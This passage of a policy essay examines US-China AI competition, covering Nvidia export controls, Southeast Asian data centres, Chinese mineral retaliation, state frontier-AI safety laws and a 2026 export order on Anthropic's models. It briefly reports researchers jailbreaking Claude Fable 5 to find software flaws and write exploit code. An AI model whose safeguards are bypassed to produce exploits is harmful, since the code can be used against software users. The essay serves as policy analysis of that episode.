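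Kress has an interest in calming investors, and the forecast might have risen further without the rule. But her reasoning is sound, because while Nvidia cannot make enough chips to meet demand, losing Chinese buyers mostly changes who gets them. Revenue falls only if the remaining buyers pay less because they face less competition. On quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, a 1% price drop would cost Nvidia about $1.1 billion.

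The shortage also strengthens the strategic case against selling to China. A chip sold to Alibaba supplies a Chinese competitor and leaves one fewer for American developers. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). If American customers already want more chips than Nvidia can make, following that principle would leave few for China.

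If supply catches up with demand, selling a chip to China will not leave American buyers with fewer, and a ban will cost Nvidia the full price of the chip. In one early sign of weaker demand, Kress said smaller cloud companies faced higher borrowing costs and were recalculating how much they could afford to build. Nvidia is exposed if these companies struggle. The investment bank Jefferies counts $61 billion in Nvidia's equity investments and $164.5 billion in lease guarantees and commitments to support cloud capacity, according to Business Today's *US China chip war escalates*. In a slump, Chinese customers would be worth much more to Nvidia than they are now.

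### Research budgets

ITIF argues that US sales alone cannot pay for the research behind each new generation of chips. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, by ITIF's president (Castro 2026), makes a similar case against the controls. ITIF's supporters include corporations, foundations and individuals. Chip companies would profit from the policy ITIF recommends, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

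ITIF's argument does not fit Nvidia's recent results. Nvidia earned $57 billion in the quarter to October 2025 and more than twice as much in the same quarter a year later. Licensed Hopper sales to China made up only about 2% of the later total. Nvidia now has far more money for research than it had when China was a major customer. ITIF is right that the American market might be too small by itself, but Nvidia also sells to the rest of the world.

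Companies that have not benefited from the AI boom may have suffered more. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, examines American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not target. The economists found no evidence that the suppliers replaced these customers with others in the United States or friendly countries. The suppliers' profits, employment and bank borrowing fell.

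The economists also found that the affected suppliers lost $130 billion in market value, measured by abnormal returns, the part of a share-price change that movements in the wider market do not explain. This is an estimate of what investors expected, and investors can overreact. The study covers controls on many kinds of customer and appeared too early to include the last two years of AI spending. Its main results concern finances and jobs, which could suffer without a company cutting its research. To test ITIF's claim directly, economists would have to compare research spending at companies that lost Chinese sales with spending at similar companies that did not.

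### Does selling keep China dependent?

Huang puts more weight on influence than on revenue. Developers who write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, have to rewrite and test much of it to switch to Huawei's chips. While they stay with Nvidia, they find faults and build tools that improve its platform for others. Huang said in 2025 that America wins when models like DeepSeek and Qwen run best on American hardware. That November he said America had to "win the support of every developer", including those in China, according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia prepares for exponential growth in AI inference*.

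FDD replies that Beijing will not allow lasting dependence on American chips, whatever Washington does. Even Castro, who wants the United States to sell more, acknowledges that Chinese agencies and industry associations have opposed a return to American suppliers after Washington eased its rules.

China's dependence on American chips is also hard to use as leverage. It gives Washington leverage only if Washington might cut off the supply, and every time it does, as with the H20 ban, customers look for alternatives. American suppliers would keep more customers if Washington promised never to cut China off, but Washington would then have no leverage over them.

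Renting chips to Chinese developers comes closest to solving this problem. Those who rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia kept writing software for Nvidia hardware, while the chips stayed where their owners could switch them off. The November rule gives up some of this dependence on Nvidia to deny China computing power now. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research expects a severe short-term shortage for Chinese technology companies but also "a massive long-term catalyst for decoupling", according to Mint's *People react to US AI chip curbs that threaten data centre boom*.

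Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who opposes selling the chips, wrote in January 2026 that sales would boost China's own chip industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). If he is right that the next few years matter most, Washington would give China computing power when it is most valuable, in return for influence that Beijing is already trying to end.

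Both men have commercial interests; Anthropic, for instance, competes with Chinese developers. Huang's judgement about China has also come under attack. He resigned on 12 November after reports of affairs, one of them with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied for him, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). According to Representative Gregory Meeks, Nvidia's Huang acknowledged in closed testimony on 1 December that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied.

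Two days later, Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, where Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of having spent years raising Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. His conduct matters for enforcement, but it doesn't show whether selling chips makes China dependent.

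### Dutch and Japanese toolmakers

American companies account for 41% of the value added in chipmaking equipment, and Europe and Japan for 24% each, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. China is a large customer, and Business Today cites an estimate that its market for this equipment was worth $49 billion in 2025.

Controls on chipmaking equipment affect allies differently depending on which countries adopt them. If Washington acts alone, a Chinese factory may buy from Tokyo Electron instead of Applied Materials, so the American company loses a sale and China still gets the machine. American Action Forum says that American controls have historically been stricter than those in Europe and Asia, which let foreign companies supply what American companies could not. If the Netherlands and Japan adopt the same limits, China has far fewer alternatives, but Dutch and Japanese companies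 lose sales too.

American toolmakers therefore have a reason to want stricter rules for their foreign competitors. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would press allied governments to adopt similar restrictions. It would also stop restricted Chinese companies from buying through subsidiaries and extend American authority to more foreign-made products that rely on American technology.

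Dutch and Japanese officials could reasonably ask what their countries would get in return for giving up sales. Washington wants them to do so for a shared lead in AI, yet it has approved H200 exports to China in exchange for 25% of the revenue and suspended a rule on Chinese subsidiaries during trade talks. An ally that permanently bans exports of a machine cannot be sure that the American policy behind the request will last.

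South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers adjusted to the latest rules by suspending some shipments to Chinese customers after the November announcement, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

### Southeast Asia's data centres

The November rule disrupted the supply of AI chips to Southeast Asia almost immediately. Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other server makers to stop shipping AI GPUs to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) describes the halt as temporary. One cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply for a licence as the 90-day deadline for existing services approached.

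Banks have stopped issuing about $500 million in credit to Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company with a contract to supply ByteDance, because they doubt the chips will arrive. IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* reports that in Malaysia, shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two companies tied to the data-centre boom, each fell by nearly 20% on 17 November. Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit (about $94 billion) of data-centre investment since 2021, and Thailand had attracted about $22.6 billion by February 2026.

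The damage will probably be uneven. Ming San Soong, an analyst at MBSB Research, expects Malaysian sites that serve large American cloud companies to cope better than those relying on Chinese AI customers. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* quotes another analyst, Lim Siew Khee, who expects investment to slow into 2027 while companies wait for clarity about licences, but thinks demand from local businesses and governments should sustain wider data-centre investment.

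Part of the boom existed only because of the earlier controls. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that demand for AI chips had moved from China to Southeast Asia. Countries there are now losing business they gained because of American policy, but their companies still built data centres and borrowed money under rules that were usually read as allowing them to serve Chinese customers.

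The region could also bear this cost for very little strategic benefit. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese companies could rent computing power in Virginia instead of Malaysia, a risk raised in the ChinaTalk discussion. American data centre operators would then gain the business that Malaysian operators lost, while Chinese developers kept their computing power. However, American officials could monitor the data centres more easily.

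### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China supplies several materials that chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Gallium is used in power electronics and radio chips. China is also the leading producer of germanium, a metal used in infrared lenses and optical fibre.

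Beijing has restricted these materials in several steps, most of them during disputes over chips.

| Date | China's measure | Main trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium exports | American and allied chip controls | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Biden's controls on memory and chipmaking tools | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
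| December 2024 | Ban on supplying dual-use goods to American military users | Same controls | In force |
| October 2025 | Wider controls on rare earths | Trade dispute, soon after the American "Affiliates Rule" | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

These measures did damage. The price of gallium jumped after August 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). China's December 2024 ban caused shortages in the United States, and some companies rerouted shipments through third countries to get around it, as Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports. Western governments are paying for new refineries, but these are probably years from producing much.

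China's restrictions on mineral exports are only partly a response to the chip controls. It restricted seven rare earths in April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, and those restrictions helped push Washington into the truce that Trump and Xi reached that October. Even without chip controls, China would have had the minerals and a trade war in which to use them as leverage. The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony is the clearest case of retaliation for the controls, and Beijing has never suspended the part that covers the American military.

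The November 2026 rule seemed likely to provoke another round of retaliation. *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. The suspension of the minerals ban was due to end on 27 November, so Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension lapse.

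Beijing instead extended the suspension by two months on 24 November, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and the rule took effect. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told NDTV that Xi's best option was to preserve his relationship with Trump, because officials in Beijing knew that divisions within the American administration were behind the latest controls. Restricting rare earths again would have ended the truce and strengthened the American officials who wanted more controls.

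The extension also maintains the threat of an export ban. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026) that it roughly aligns the expiry date with the end of the tariff truce on 10 January. China's licensing system remains in place, so officials can still delay individual shipments. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Washington's plan for a 20% duty on Chinese goods, announced in late November, will give them another dispute to discuss.

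### The order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two American AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

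Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and used the model to look for software flaws and write code that exploited them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government. On 12 June BIS ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

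The government did not publish the letter, so its exact reasoning for the order is uncertain. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and that other models already on the market could do the same things. A security researcher who had seen the work called it defensive research rather than a jailbreak. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

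BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, which cover software and technical information as well as goods. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), so the order could apply to a foreign national in Anthropic's San Francisco office. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

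The law is awkward to apply to a hosted model. If Anthropic sent the model's parameters to a company in Germany, that would clearly be an export. But when a German customer uses Claude over the internet, the parameters stay on Anthropic's servers and the customer receives only the answers. Hoefer asks whether the export would be the parameters, the act of running the model or the capability itself. Renting chips raises the same problem, but in that case BIS can at least say that an American chip crossed a border.

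BIS could have stated its position in a public rule and invited comments. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule included a published control on model parameters. Without such a rule, a developer planning a new model has the June order as a precedent but no published threshold to check the model against.

The episode showed allies how quickly they could lose access to American AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no remedy under their contracts. The paper argues that frontier models are becoming part of national cyber defence, so relying on foreign ones is a security weakness. It also says the risk lies mostly in the future, because attackers still succeed mainly through basic failures such as unpatched software.

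Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access, share computing resources with their neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve. A government cannot withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded. But Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so an American order meant to protect national security has given allies a reason to adopt Chinese AI.

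The government eased the order after two weeks. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff, or to a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). About 100 American organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Allied users had to wait for the Commerce Department to lift the controls on both models, which it did on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

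In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models. It added classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests, and warned that they would sometimes block harmless ones too. It also promised the government earlier access to models that could affect national security and information about jailbreaks and misuse, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. These commitments continued after the 18-day order ended. Anthropic was still working to give more partners access to Mythos 5, and hoped to include some outside the United States.

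## Does regulating AI developers at home weaken the United States against China?

The rules that American states have so far imposed on frontier AI developers probably shorten the United States' lead over China by days rather than months. They require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to get government approval before releasing a model. Rules on the schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI could do more harm, because they reach far more organisations. China also regulates its own AI services, in some ways more strictly.

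### The argument and its advocates

The case against regulation rests on four claims: rules raise developers' expenses or slow their work; Chinese developers do not face the same rules; the American lead is so small that even a modest delay could end it; and losing the lead would be worse than the harms the rules might prevent. The argument fails if any of these claims is false. For example, a burdensome rule gives China no advantage if Chinese companies face a similar one.

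Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, wrote in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance." He expected Beijing to spread its AI wherever it builds 5G networks, lends money for infrastructure or offers popular apps. The Decoder summarised his remedy as letting American companies build aggressively without government interference. He also feared that large companies would use claims about AI risk to win rules that shut out competitors, an objection unrelated to China.

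Vice President Vance made the first step the theme of a speech in Paris in February 2025, warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as quoted by Abiri. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the same reasoning to military AI, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Arbel and Tokson. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

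### From privacy to AI safety

Well before any state regulated frontier models, technology companies were arguing that regulation at home would help China. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* documents the same argument in competition policy. Sheryl Sandberg, then a senior Facebook executive, said in 2019 that nobody was going to break up China's technology companies. In 2021, twelve former security officials warned that antitrust bills would help China, and a week later the press revealed their ties to large technology companies.

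AI safety became the main target in 2024, when California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. A website funded by Andreessen's firm said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though he gave other reasons. A year later the Meta-funded American Edge Project ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive argued that uncoordinated state laws would let China surge ahead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan. Its president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's firm then launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies they said would help China gain AI supremacy.

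Companies have made much the same argument against privacy law, antitrust and safety testing, so they seem to use it against any rule they face. That is a good reason to check the argument, but it could still be right. Many officials sincerely believed that the United States was in an AI race with China, and Biden's officials cited that race to justify chip controls that cost Nvidia billions. Transformer is not neutral either, since its main funder also supports work on catastrophic risks from AI.

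### The fight over state laws

The argument's biggest test came in 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Advertisements for the ban said that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of the administration's main attempts to override these laws has been a statute.

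Congress has since moved towards a narrower ban on state AI laws, paired with federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden certain state laws for three years. Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would also create federal duties on incidents, audits and safety assessments, so supporting it does not mean opposing regulation.

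On 19 November Trahan proposed reversing much of the ban, so that states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so a ban that only overrides state safety laws is unlikely to pass in 2027.

The dispute does not divide neatly by party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, wants his state to require published safety plans and incident reports. He criticised even the three-year ban, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

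### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, and most of the definitions and duties are the same in all three. Each covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The cluster of ten thousand H100s in the earlier training example would need more than nine months to perform that many. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

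California's law, SB 53, aims at catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, requires large developers to:

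- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year
- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally
- report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

New York's RAISE Act requires the same framework. It also comes closest to a licence, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without first filing a statement about its ownership and contacts. The developer must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the supervising office's costs. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid share. Legislators dropped the outside audit requirement and whistleblower protections that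 earlier drafts contained, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

Illinois restored the audits. It is the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the law's deadlines, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the fines.

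| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

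A $3 million fine is 0.6% of the minimum revenue at which a company counts as a large developer. The fines are therefore too small to endanger a frontier company, and perhaps too small to change its behaviour.

Lawyers disagree about whether the state laws amount to a patchwork. Levi and colleagues call them one, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says that the three states have in effect created a national framework, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also finds a common template. On frontier safety, the laws are closer to a common template than a patchwork, because one safety framework should satisfy most requirements of all three laws and a company can follow the strictest deadline everywhere.

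The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is more convincing for AI law as a whole than for frontier laws. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, argues that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. But the heaviest duties in the frontier laws don't apply to small businesses, and very few could afford to train a model large enough to be covered.

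### One or two per cent

In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander roughly estimated what such laws cost. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, spend $5 million and $15 million a year respectively. He allowed $25 million for a company like OpenAI to do similar work, and assumed that training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% of training costs in all. He added another 1% for future requirements such as outside audits, which Illinois has since adopted, and location checks for chips.

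If a company's training budget is fixed, a 2% cost leaves less for computing power. An American model that would have used ten times as much compute as China's best would use about 9.8 times as much (10 ÷ 1.02). If training runs grow fivefold a year, the earlier formula for turning a compute ratio into time gives the delay.

| Added cost | Remaining compute lead | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 times | 2 days |
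| 2% | 9.8 times | 4 to 5 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 22 days |
| 100% | 5 times | 5 months |

Alexander's estimate rests on guesses and private conversations rather than company accounts, and it depends heavily on his very high figure for training costs. If a training run cost $2.5 billion, the same $25 million of testing would be 1% of that, and the tenfold allowance for everything else would raise it to 10%. The loss would still be only about three weeks. To cause a loss of five months, regulation would have to double the cost of training, for example through ten separate rules costing 10% each.

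Delaying the release of a finished model has a different effect from adding to a developer's costs. If a law held every new model back for three months, American users would lose three months of its benefits, however much compute the developer had. The three state laws set no waiting period. A developer must publish its risk assessment before or when it releases a model, so it loses only the time the assessment takes, and the largest companies already assess their models.

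The federal government's export order of June 2026 kept Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market for 18 days, a longer interruption than Alexander's central estimate.

Some proposed federal powers could have a much larger effect. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). An estimate based on the price of testing does not account for how long such an order might last. The order's effect on the race with China would also depend on whether other American developers were close behind the one that had to stop.

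### Rules on users

Alexander takes the race argument more seriously when it concerns rules on organisations that use AI. His example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which would have required institutions that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring, to check every year for "algorithmic discrimination". They would also have had to tell the people affected and let them appeal. Only a few very rich companies train frontier models, but a law like this reaches thousands of small organisations, and some of them might avoid AI altogether.

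The act never took effect. In May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a lighter law that begins in January 2027, as Morrison Foerster (2026) reports. The new law drops the yearly assessments and compulsory risk programmes (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*). It mainly requires notices and disclosures, which lowers each organisation's compliance costs, but more organisations must comply because, as Alston & Bird points out, the law no longer exempts small businesses that use AI.

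By then Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original act, although no court had ruled. The episode suggests that states can correct an expensive law before it does much damage, at least when powerful opponents challenge it.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a historical reason to worry about users in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that industrial revolutions have favoured countries that spread a broadly useful technology through their whole economy over those that led the most advanced industries. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but in Ding's account the United States still pulled ahead because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could put new machinery to work in many kinds of factory.

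If AI follows this pattern, releasing an American model a few days later matters little compared with how well hospitals, factories and offices learn to use AI. Chinese policy appears to share this emphasis. Transformer notes that China's AI+ Initiative, the main plan for its national AI strategy, is about applying AI across industries and never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

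Ding and Alexander disagree about which country has the advantage in adoption. Alexander expects China to do best in applications, because it already leads in advanced manufacturing and can override objections about jobs or copyright. Ding has argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. Either way, a badly designed rule on AI users could hurt the United States more than SB 53 does.

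The industry's largest cost estimate is also mainly about adoption. CCIA's chief economist calculated that overriding state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Of that, $561 billion would be extra tax revenue from businesses adopting AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cautions that the figure depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers every kind of state AI law, so even if it is right, it is not evidence that safety rules for frontier developers are expensive.

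### China's own rules

*Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 newsletter post from Navigating AI Risks, gives evidence that China does restrain its technology companies. The post disputes a claim by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who told an interviewer, "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." Xi Jinping's 2021 campaign against technology companies wiped about $1 trillion off their market value. Since 2022, companies have had to submit security assessments of their recommendation algorithms, which decide what users see, and disclose the data behind them.

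China extended this system to generative AI in August 2023. Before a company offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, it must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It must also keep the chatbot's answers within the political limits that apply to other Chinese media. Rules in force since September 2025 require labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, including hidden labels in the files. Further rules for humanlike services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026.

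The regulator enforces these rules mainly by controlling access to the market. It can refuse to register a service, order changes or make a company suspend it. None of the three American state laws gives officials comparable power to examine and reject a chatbot before its release. Even Shyam Sankar of the defence contractor Palantir, who opposes slowing American AI, complained in 2023 that China required its models to "display socialist characteristics", and worried that such models might become the world's standard.

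The second step in the race argument is therefore wrong as its advocates usually put it, but a narrower version is right. China's generative AI rules apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt development that stays inside a company. They restrict what a chatbot may say far more than how a developer trains a model or uses it internally, which California's law does cover. A Chinese company can train its next model and release it abroad without first passing the domestic content checks. Beijing can also relax enforcement if it decides the rules are holding back an important company.

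American state laws may also apply to Chinese developers. Morrison Foerster notes that California's law is not expressly limited to companies based in the state, and New York's covers any frontier model that a company deploys even partly in New York. But DeepSeek trained V3 with about a thirtieth of the computing power that would bring the model under these laws. If a larger Chinese model did qualify, a state attorney general would have great difficulty collecting a fine from a developer in China.

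### Is the lead worth the sacrifice?

The third and fourth steps concern the lead. Recent evaluations put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind, so advocates of the race argument are right that the lead in models is short. Alexander is also right that the lead in compute is large. His central estimate is that safety rules would use up four or five days of a months-long lead.

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security should come first, and asks whether deregulation improves it. He thinks the "Regulation Sacrifice" fails for three reasons. AI abilities spread too quickly for deregulation to give the country a lasting lead. Good rules often help companies innovate by reducing uncertainty. Removing oversight also makes the country less safe, because it makes cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons easier and later encourages companies to release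 systems they cannot control.

Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic, which says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models to train their own. This supports Representative Casar's argument that slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too. A rule that delays an American model may therefore shrink the American lead by less than the length of the delay.

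The best reply to Abiri is that a short lead can make speed more valuable. Losing two months matters more when the lead is six months than when it is six years. A short lead can also be useful while it lasts, for example if a country uses a new model to repair its own software before its enemies have one as good. And if AI systems learned to improve themselves, whoever got there first might keep extending their lead. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because improvements in AI tend to need ever more resources and will eventually run into limits on chips and electricity. But they treat self-improvement as the one way a lead might last.

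This reply works against a rule that causes months of delay, but not against one that causes only days, unless the race is extraordinarily close. It also doesn't answer Abiri's third reason. A country that gets a dangerous system first because it skipped the tests may also be the first to suffer an accident from it.

Abiri's claim that rules help innovation has weaker support. He acknowledges that much of the research is about environmental regulation. One review he cites, by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato (2017), found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. A carmaker's foreign competitors have to meet the same environmental standards to sell in the same market, but Chinese AI developers can serve their home market, and much of the world, without following American rules.

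Evidence on data regulation is less favourable to Abiri. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, found that after the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018, young European technology companies completed fewer funding rounds and raised less money than similar American ones. This contradicts a general claim that investors prefer regulated markets. The largest AI investments have also gone to the United States, which has few AI-specific laws, though its chips, capital and large technology companies explain much of that.

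The result does not apply well to SB 53. The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, including companies with a handful of employees, while state frontier laws put their main duties on companies that already earn more than $500 million a year. The study also measured only the GDPR's initial effects. The European experience is a better warning about laws like Colorado's.

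### Protecting the models and winning trust

Safety rules could also lengthen the American lead if they made it harder to steal a finished model's parameters, or weights. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights and to follow the plan they publish. Astral Codex Ten calls it the strictest existing AI cybersecurity regulation.

This protection could outweigh the delay caused by the rules even if it were modest. Suppose a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead. Rules that caused a delay of four and a half days would make up for it if they lowered the chance of a theft by about two percentage points. If the delay were 22 days, they would need to lower the chance by about ten points.

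SB 53 may not achieve even the smaller reduction, because it sets no minimum standard of security. A company with a weak plan can comply by following it, and may leave sensitive details out of the published version. The law also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A company that discovered foreign spies had quietly copied its model might therefore have nothing to report under that heading, though a law written mainly to protect the American lead would cover that case first.

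Public trust is harder to measure but could matter more. *Regulate or Compete?* cites a survey in which 78% of Chinese respondents, but only 35% of Americans, agreed that products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. People who distrust AI may adopt it more slowly, which would be a serious disadvantage if Ding is right. They may also vote against it. In one exit poll at the November 2026 elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres.

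Restrictions on data centres directly reduce computing power, so public hostility could reduce the American lead more than safety testing does. Alexander thinks a rule that halved the chance of a catastrophe would probably be worth 1% of training costs, because governments tend to overreact after an accident. But many objections to data centres are about electricity bills, water and land, and a law requiring safety reports from OpenAI would not address those. Nobody has shown that the laws in California, New York or Illinois have made people more willing to use AI.

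### Opposing safety rules and selling chips

Alexander accuses some opponents of AI regulation of ignoring a much larger threat to the American lead. He says they call safety rules a gift to China but support selling China the chips it lacks. His main example is David Sacks, who opposed safety regulation as Trump's AI adviser and worked to loosen chip controls.

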